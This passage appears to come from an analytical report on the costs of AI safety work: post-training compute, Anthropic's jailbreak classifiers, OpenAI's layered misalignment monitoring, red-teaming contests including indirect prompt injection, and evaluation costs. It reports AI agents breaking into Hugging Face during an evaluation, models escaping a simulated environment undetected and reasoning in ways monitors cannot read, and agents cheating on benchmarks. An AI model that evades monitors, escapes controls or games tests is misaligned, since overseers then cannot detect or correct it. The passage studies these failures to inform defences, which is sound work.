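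Computing for reinforcement learning has grown too, although estimates of its share conflict. Lambert wrote in early 2025 that post-training could account for 40% or more of the computing behind models like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of training cost at that stage. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated the best share for reinforcement learning rather than the actual one. For the models it studied, which are tiny by current standards, the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

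Ai2's runs give a firmer comparison. Reinforcement learning for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 2,880 GPU-hours. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it took about 28 days on 224 chips for Olmo 3.1, an extended version of Olmo 3 that has fewer than half as many parameters as Tülu 3. That is about 150,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many. Ettinger and colleagues had meanwhile made reinforcement learning four times as fast. Experience with Tülu 3 may have helped, but they don't separate its effect from that of better methods. Ai2 used the compute this saved, and far more, for extra training because the model was still improving when the run had to stop.

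### How much of this is alignment?

Most of the new reinforcement learning has little to do with human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model has solved a mathematics problem or followed a precise instruction, and rewards it if so. According to Lambert, GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through imitation training and then stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent, and for general use. A company with no interest in safety would still pay for most of that training.

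Post-training is therefore a joint cost, so its rise doesn't show that alignment has become more expensive. One could count all of it as alignment, none of it, or only the part that uses data made specifically for safety. Tülu 3 is a good test case because Lambert and colleagues published the number of prompts of each kind. The last column of the table assigns part of each stage's computing to safety, in proportion to the share of its prompts that are safety prompts.

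| Stage of Tülu 3, 70B | GPU-hours | Safety prompts | GPU-hours for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 3,200 | 11.8% | 378 |
| Preference training with DPO | 1,216 | 15.0% | 182 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,880 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 7,296 | | 560 |

At $2 an hour, alignment cost about $14,600 if all post-training counts as alignment, $1,100 if only safety data counts, and nothing if none of it counts. In the same proportions, alignment would account for $1 million, $77,000 or none of the cost of a $1 million project. The $77,000 figure assumes that staff time and experiments divide the same way as computing, which is doubtful. Even the computing figure is approximate, because answers vary in length and the preference data differed slightly between model sizes.

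Counting all post-training spending as alignment spending fits the broad definition of alignment, but it includes training that can make a model less safe. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 94.4 on safety after imitation training, 89.0 after preference training and 88.3 after reinforcement learning. Leaving out all post-training spending would be right only if customers demanded every part of post-training, including the refusals.

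Counting safety data gives the closest estimate of the cost a developer could avoid by ignoring safety. When Lambert and colleagues left that data out of the imitation training of their smallest model, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most of its other skills hardly changed. This count still leaves out any safety that comes from general training and the work of testing for safety.

The choice of rule can determine whether alignment seems to be taking more or less compute, even if no one has become better or worse at it. Suppose Ai2 repeated the 70-billion-parameter run with ten times as much reinforcement learning and changed nothing else. If all post-training counts as alignment, the compute spent on alignment would rise about 4.6-fold. If only safety data counts, it would stay at 560 GPU-hours, and its share of post-training would drop from 7.7% to 1.7%.

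### Late entrants

Small teams once had trouble reproducing RLHF. *Tülu 3: The next era in open post-training* reports that open projects couldn't afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. DPO and AI-generated preference labels later made preference training feasible for them. In one of Ai2's comparisons, DPO took four hours on one machine, while reinforcement learning with a reward model took 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower. Lambert and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning less, so it might have scored higher with more tuning.

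By November 2026, Mercor was making the same case to ordinary companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that a company starting from an open model can do its own post-training with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". This is a sales pitch, but the $15,000 cost of Tülu 3's final computing makes it believable.

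Only some of the ways a late entrant can save money involve learning. Tülu 3 started from a base model that Meta had paid to train, and many of its example answers came from GPT-4o. Both savings came from using other companies' models rather than learning how to build them. The team also learned from other organisations by using published methods, including DPO. Knowledge has spread from small teams to large ones too. Lambert says that Tülu 3 gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then made it popular with R1.

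Denain and Wu looked for signs of such savings in company accounts. A follower that knows what works should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up more of its research computing. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese followers, compared with 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the final runs of its video models, though that understates the share for its other models. Even a clear difference would not have shown that MiniMax had learned from others' methods, because it may have copied a model's behavior instead. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

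Shared suppliers are a more promising route for real learning, as they were for power companies. Foody says that what Mercor learns from leading AI developers improves its work for other companies, and vice versa. Mercor also hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A supplier that has learned to write better tests or train better annotators could use those skills for a customer with no experience of its own.

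One could test whether a newcomer has learned from earlier developers or only copied them by asking it to fix a kind of failure that no published data set covers, without training on a leading model's answers. If it still solved the problem more cheaply than earlier developers had solved similar ones, it would have learned something from them. The spending record contains no such case. It mostly shows newcomers reproducing what others have already achieved, and sometimes only part of it. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 slightly outscored Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on general skills, 79.0 to 78.1, but scored only 72.2 on safety, compared with 86.8. A newcomer that reproduces only the skills customers notice will spend less, whether or not it has learned to do alignment more cheaply.

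## Successive versions of deployed classifiers and monitors

Preference training is hard to compare from year to year because developers keep changing what they train models to do. A classifier that blocks one kind of dangerous conversation is easier to compare because its task is narrower. Anthropic has built two generations of such a classifier and published what each cost to run, which allows a better before-and-after comparison than the spending records do.

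The classifiers guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. Staff wrote rules about what Claude may discuss, which allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generated many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers.

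The first generation of this protection raised the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The second generation, from January 2026, adds about 1% to the computing needed and refuses 0.05% of traffic.

### How the second generation saves computing

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed weaknesses in judging the two separately. They switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was safer but used 50% more compute, because a larger language model now read the answers.

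The team then reduced the computing required by using a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't bother the user, so the small classifier can raise many of them. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses Claude's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation required for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly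 21,000 times as many.

Training a good probe was harder than running one. The probe has to score answers before they are finished, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training teaches the probe to flag that paragraph too. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd value couldn't trigger it. A probe trained without either change let through the most attacks.

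In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the system combines their scores. In tests, a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

The table lists the four designs in order. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got acceptable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer was acceptable if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer.

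| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### Which baseline

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but they compare the finished system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

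The 23.7% and 1% figures use a different baseline, the computing needed to run Claude without classifiers. They roughly agree with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. However, the percentage depends on the size of the guarded model. The 23.7% applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger one. If a smaller model needed a third as much computing per answer as Opus 4, the same classifier work would add about 3%.

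The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is less reliable. The first figure represents 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic reports was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the first design on real traffic, it refused 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and they rose in the last step, when the probe replaced the small classifier. A developer can also partly choose its refusal rate by changing the score at which the system blocks an exchange.

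### The hours of red-teaming

A cheaper classifier is evidence of progress only if it is at least as hard to break. Anthropic first tested a prototype that was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, and none of them succeeded.

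In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week, this time with eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, and all entrants together spent more than 10,000 hours.

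Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system, and they found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. For the three earlier designs in the table, Cunningham and colleagues report the number of attempts but not the total hours. There were 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers, 226,000 on the exchange classifier and 569,000 on the cascade.

These numbers are too small to show that the final system is safer than the first. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

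Anthropic also changed the tests between designs. For the last two, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The larger top prize and extra information probably made the attackers stronger, so safety plausibly at least held steady while the cost fell. But bounty hunters are not the strongest attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

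### Redesign or experience

The published figures make it possible to divide up the saving. The exchange classifier multiplied the cost by 1.5. A newer large classifier, together with more efficient software for running it, divided the cost by about 3. The cascade accounts for the rest of the saving at that step, a factor of about 1.8, and the probe divided the cost by another 8:

1.5 / (3 × 1.8 × 8) = 0.035

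This matches the 3.5 in the table. On a logarithmic scale, which counts equal percentage cuts equally, the probe accounted for about 55% of the saving from the peak, the newer classifier and its software for 29%, and the cascade for 16%. The last two shares are approximate. The small classifier cost a third as much as the large one, and 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Those two figures alone imply that the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 2.3.

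Most of the probe's compute saving came from removing the small classifier, which had used 77% of the cascade's compute. The rest came from escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%. The saving was smaller on real traffic than in the laboratory. On a fixed collection of attacks, a probe combined with a classifier beat the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. At the 5.5% escalation rate on real traffic, the saving is about 18-fold.

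Almost all of the fall therefore came from new designs and a newer model. The more efficient software is the most likely case of learning by doing in the factory sense, but Cunningham and colleagues don't separate its effect from that of the newer model. Much of the knowledge behind the redesign was also available outside Anthropic. OpenAI was already putting a topic filter in front of a classifier that used more compute in 2025, and researchers had been training linear probes on activations since at least 2016.

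Operating experience also informed the design and testing of the classifiers. Known failures led to the exchange classifier, which made the system more expensive to run. Anthropic used past attacks to help decide how readily the small classifier should flag a conversation, and it used real traffic to measure how often each design would refuse a request. But the classifiers still learned from synthetic conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training data that is closer to real traffic as future work. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available examples, and training on more did not improve it.

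Experience may still have helped Anthropic find the new designs. Several of the same people worked on both generations, and they had seen where the first one was weak and what it cost. This fits Arrow's view that people learn by solving new problems. A newcomer could now copy the designs from the paper but might not have invented them.

The researchers also list practical lessons. For example, software bugs can create a way past an otherwise sound classifier, and recomputing activations during training is faster than storing them. Such lessons should make the next version quicker to build, but the overhead would not reflect this. It also leaves out the prizes and the work of the paper's 29 authors.

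### Why two generations can't fix a learning rate

With one cost before and one after, Wright's law gives the exponent directly:

b = ln(C1/C2) / ln(x2/x1)

The costs are 23.7% and about 1%. The trouble is choosing x, the cumulative experience.

| Growth in experience between the two generations | Learning rate that fits exactly |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 96% |
| 10-fold | 61% |
| 100-fold | 38% |
| 1,000-fold | 27% |

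Experience doubled if it is measured in generations of the system built. Measured in red-teamers' attempts on the four designs, it rose 2.4-fold, from 695,000 to 1.69 million, which gives a learning rate of 92%. Measured in exchanges screened, it could have grown by a factor of hundreds as Anthropic moved from a demonstration to real traffic. Wright's law fits perfectly with any of these measures, because it has two adjustable numbers and can pass through any two points. A curve in which cost falls with time, and experience has no effect, can also pass through both points.

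Using all four designs doesn't solve the problem, because the first step alone would give a negative learning rate and every later step changed the technology. A year of cost records for one unchanged design would be better evidence about the effect of practice than a third redesign.

Whatever caused the fall, another 24-fold reduction in the computing used for this job would save less than 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

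Goodfire reported a larger saving in October 2026, with the cost of monitoring a million exchanges falling from about $200,000 to $185, a factor of more than a thousand. But Goodfire sells probe-based monitoring, and the saving could be evidence of learning only if both monitors met the same safety target.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of a far more expensive system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring in response.

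OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads.

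The probes check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing at each stage. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning text and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists the layers as probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

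According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. The monitoring is therefore unlikely to drive them directly to a rival, but it can still slow research. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead means OpenAI can do about 17% less of the monitored work. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing is monitored, so the effect on the whole company is unknown.

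It is tempting to put OpenAI's 20% beside the 23.7% of Anthropic's first classifiers and expect a similar fall. But OpenAI already uses cheap probes and escalation, the two ideas behind most of Anthropic's saving. The overhead of such a system is approximately

probe cost + share of work escalated × relative cost of review

where the relative cost of review is the computing used to review a piece of work, divided by the computing used to produce it. The probe cost is close to zero. Anthropic's overhead of 1% and escalation rate of 5.5% imply that a review takes about 18% as much computing as the exchange itself, though the two figures come from traffic to different models. If OpenAI escalated the same share, each review would have to take 3.6 times as much computing as the work under review.

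That is possible, because an investigator may have to follow a long task through many steps, while Anthropic's classifier looks for one kind of content in a conversation. OpenAI may also be escalating a much larger share of the work. In that case practice could help, since staff who have examined many false alarms can adjust the earlier layers to ignore similar ones.

The August announcement gives no earlier overhead figure to compare with the 20%, so it can't show whether the overhead of monitoring a given amount of work has fallen. It does show that OpenAI took on overhead for monitoring it had not done before.

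The extra monitoring may have been worth the money. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the break-in, in which the company concludes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the attack, so the system may do worse against an unfamiliar one. As with the early scrubbers, experience raised the cost of safety by showing that the cheaper arrangement was inadequate.

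### Newer models are harder to monitor

A monitor with a constant overhead provides constant safety only if it keeps catching the same share of misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this monitorability, which its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system.

OpenAI's findings on monitoring models' reasoning have become less reassuring. In early evaluations, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning text worked far better than checking only their actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI presented the models' lack of control over that text as good news for safety in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, OpenAI had concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability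 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent. That conclusion rests on two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write.

AISI's test results are consistent with this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

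凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from AISI's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. In another test, models tried to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name, reached 32%.

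AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often monitors fail in ordinary use. The model also refused to try in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected success. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported declines in their own latest models.

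Anthropic's classifiers are less exposed to this trend than OpenAI's monitor, because a dangerous answer has to reach the user to do harm, and the exchange classifier reads everything the user receives. An agent's misconduct may leave much less evidence, particularly if the agent's written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing.

Meeting a fixed safety target can become much more expensive for a monitor of agents. Suppose a monitor used to miss 15% of misconduct and now misses 45%. If repeated reviews made independent mistakes, two reviews would miss 20% and three would miss 9%, so getting back to 15% would take about 2.4 times as much reviewing. At a learning rate of 20%, experience would have to double almost four times to offset the increase. In practice, similar monitors tend to miss the same things, which makes the target even more expensive to meet, and no number of reviews will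 catch misconduct that leaves no trace in the material reviewed.

A developer that didn't adjust its monitoring would see none of this in its accounts. Its overhead might even fall, because the monitor has less text to process when the model writes less reasoning.

Better behavior could make up for weaker monitoring. When OpenAI released Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggested that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Undetected misconduct equals total misconduct multiplied by the share the monitor misses. If that share triples, total misconduct has to fall by two-thirds to keep undetected misconduct constant. Alignment training would have to achieve that reduction, which would move the cost from overhead to the development tax. Confirming that the training had worked would also be hard, because developers rely partly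 on monitors to count misconduct, and a monitor that misses more of it produces a lower count.

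## The effort that red-teaming and evaluation take

Developers can look for misconduct before release by red-teaming a model and running it through an evaluation suite. Government institutes and independent groups do the same. Red-teaming produces a count of faults, so one can calculate the cost per fault found. If practice made red-teamers more efficient, this cost would fall, provided that models stayed equally easy to break.

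### The price of a successful attack

The most complete published numbers come from public contests. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early one that offered $37,500 in prizes for tricking language models. The security company Gray Swan AI later ran two larger contests that targeted agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second. In the second contest, participants could attack only by hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email, and the agent's final answer usually had to show no sign of the attack.

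| | Spring 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per attempt | 9.5 cents | 14.7 cents |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Prize money per success rose by two-thirds from the first contest to the second, mostly because participants made fewer attempts for about the same money. Both contests offered about $86 per participant, but the average participant made about 900 attempts in the first and 585 in the second. Participants needed only 8% more attempts for each success, so the rise in prize money doesn't show that agents had become much harder to break. The contests also used different models, scenarios and rules, so even the 8% doesn't measure a change in safety.

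The full cost of finding a fault is higher than $4.63, because many of the 8,648 successes exploited the same weaknesses and the prize money doesn't cover most of the participants' time. If each of the 464 participants had spent ten hours on the contest, their time at $50 an hour would have been worth $232,000, nearly six times the prize pool.

There is little sign that the attackers improved with practice. In the later contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, even though participants saw results at once and could build on what had worked. A shrinking supply of easy attacks may have hidden any learning, since the organisers counted an identical attack on the same model and scenario only once.

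### Why a safer model makes faults more expensive

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures expert time, which better reflects the effort a search takes. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. It took more than seven hours on the later one, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. At $150 an hour, the cost of one jailbreak rose from $25 to more than $1,050.

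AISI attributes the extra effort needed to find jailbreaks to the developers rather than to a decline in its own efficiency. Several developers had added safety training, monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Progress was uneven, and AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Some recent systems gave way to basic jailbreaks, and the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology.

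The time it takes to find a fault depends on how fast the team searches and how many faults there are. If a team becomes twice as fast and the next model has a quarter as many faults, each fault takes twice as long to find, and the team would appear to be getting worse on a learning curve.

Dziemian and colleagues report that in a contest covering several models, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the contest's average prize per attempt, a success cost about $29 against Claude and $1.73 against Gemini. The attackers, prizes and weeks were the same, so this 17-fold difference mostly reflects the models rather than the attackers' skill. Stronger defences also reduced success in a ten-day contest in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, found that about 98% of the 217 active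 participants solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last.

If a system is safe enough that testers find no faults, the cost per fault is undefined. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a 2026 contest in which participants tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank pay someone it shouldn't. All 853 attacks on the hardest level failed, so the organisers kept the $5,000 prize even though the attackers had done the work.

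Those 853 failed attacks still provide some assurance. If they were independent and equally strong, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.35% of such attacks would succeed. For safe systems, the effort needed to rule out a given failure rate is therefore a better measure than the effort needed to find a fault. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 failed attacks in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A developer that tightens its target tenfold needs ten times as many attempts, however experienced its red team is.

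### Models that audit other models

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction on what to look for, such as whether a model will hide a mistake from its user. An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario and plays the user in a conversation with the target model. If the target tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor invents the result, so the researcher doesn't have to set up real files or email for the test. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. A judge model then scores the record for qualities such as deception. The researcher reads the most worrying records and revises the instruction. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, starts from a description of one kind of behavior and generates many scenarios to estimate how often it occurs.

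The potential saving is easiest to see in reading logs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) put agents through 21,730 test runs. At ten minutes each, reading every log would take one person about 3,600 hours. They used a model to help inspect the logs from four of their nine benchmarks, and found that some agents had looked up the answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, behavior that earlier evaluations had missed. The model's help probably didn't lower anyone's spending, because few teams would have paid for 3,600 hours of reading, but it made the checking more thorough.

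OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports a much larger automated search for universal jailbreaks, which took the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older AI chip. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million. A million dollars would buy about 6,700 hours of human red-teaming at $150 an hour, several times as many as people spent attacking Anthropic's latest classifiers. OpenAI still used human experts and outside testers, and called the testing more intensive than for any earlier release. Automation may or may not have lowered the cost of finding each jailbreak.

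Judge models make mistakes, so people have to check them. In the spring 2025 contest, automated systems made the first decisions and government experts settled appeals. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, uses both software and people to flag runs in which a model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If 2% of records need review, people must read 20 when a tool produces 1,000 records and 200 when it produces 10,000. Staff time falls only if the team holds the number of records steady or lets the judge model make more of the decisions.

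METR has also tested models on work similar to an auditor's and a judge's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a whole evaluation is harder than filling in a scenario that a researcher has outlined, so these results don't rule out large savings from tools like Petri, but they suggest that deciding what to test still takes skilled staff.

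### Running one model through the tests

Running an evaluation suite is cheap compared with training a model. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of taking one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Harder tests cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose runs are longer, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Testing 30 intermediate versions of that model on this one benchmark would cost a developer more than $66,000.

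These prices depend heavily on the model under test. When Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices in September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Switching from the cheaper model to the more expensive one could raise the price of the same test almost 200-fold, even if the tester was just as efficient.

Agents also take more work to test than chatbots. OpenAI explains that an agent's performance depends not only on the model but also on its tools, its budget and the software around it. Evaluators have to choose all of these and make sure they work. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one set of runs, then had to exclude the results because they discovered that the software was leaking test data to the agent.

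Some safety tests need many runs for each question. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI tests that compare a model's behavior with and without a change to the prompt, such as a hint. A monitor judges from the model's reasoning whether the change affected its answer. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. A problem is useful only if the change affects the model, because otherwise there is no effect for the monitor to detect.

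Experience improved this test without reducing the effort it takes. When monitorability appeared to fall during one OpenAI training run, Guan and colleagues traced the drop to problems on which the hint had seemed to matter only by chance. They now use 60% of each problem's 60 samples to decide whether to keep the problem and the rest to measure the result. This removes most of the false signals without adding samples, but the stricter rule also rejects more problems. Each usable problem takes 120 samples if half of the problems pass and 600 if only a tenth do.

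Staff time can matter more than computing. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which should take a day. But getting a result typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to connect the model, choose suitable software for it, fix broken tasks and review suspicious runs.

### People as the measuring stick

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, also requires people to do the tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and generally averages the times of those who succeed. It then estimates the model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

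These human baselines cost more for longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR employee, considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Two baselines for each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, or about $20,000 per task, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. At the same hourly rate, two baselines for a one-hour task would cost about $625.

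Practice can do little to reduce this cost, because METR is measuring how long people take to complete the tasks. It can become better at recruiting people and preparing tasks, but a 32-hour task still takes 32 hours. METR could save money by using fewer baselines or by estimating the times, as it already does for some tasks, but the result would be less certain.

The tasks also have to get longer. Newsroom America describes a trend in which the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months. To keep pace, a suite would need tasks eight times as long after a year, which would raise the $20,000 baseline to $160,000.

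### What system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and testing. OpenAI publishes one with each major release, so its cards should be a good place to see how testing effort has changed. The table also draws on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 August Update*, and on the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

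| OpenAI release | Testing effort |
|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | At least five outside organisations, with access to early and final versions |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology; feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Human experts, outside testers and over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search |
| GPT-5.6 update (August 2026) | First dedicated tests of behavior towards users under 18 |

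The list of tests is growing, but the unit of effort changes from row to row. One can't convert 200 partners into GPU-hours, and a partner who tried GPT-5.5 for an afternoon counts as much as one who spent a month on it. Without the hours spent on each test, the cards can't show whether the same test now takes OpenAI more or less effort.

Page count is an even weaker measure. A single sentence in the GPT-5.6 card covers all 700,000 GPU-hours, while a page of example conversations may have taken an afternoon to prepare. Developers can also add to a card after a model's release. In April 2026, OpenAI added monitorability results to the cards for o3 and three versions of GPT-5, which made the cards longer but doesn't mean the models had more testing before release. A shorter card may only mean that the developer disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading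 developers report results on capability benchmarks but few report results on responsible AI, which includes safety.

Those added results are also still valuable because they come from running the same suite on several generations of models. If OpenAI published the computing and staff time the tests required for each model, it could measure how the effort needed for a fixed set of tests changes over time.

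### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful for ruling out a dangerous ability once models pass it, and models now pass new tests quickly. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, reportedly cost about $100,000 to make, a price that shocked many academics in 2024. Within about a year, models were scoring near the highest level it could measure.

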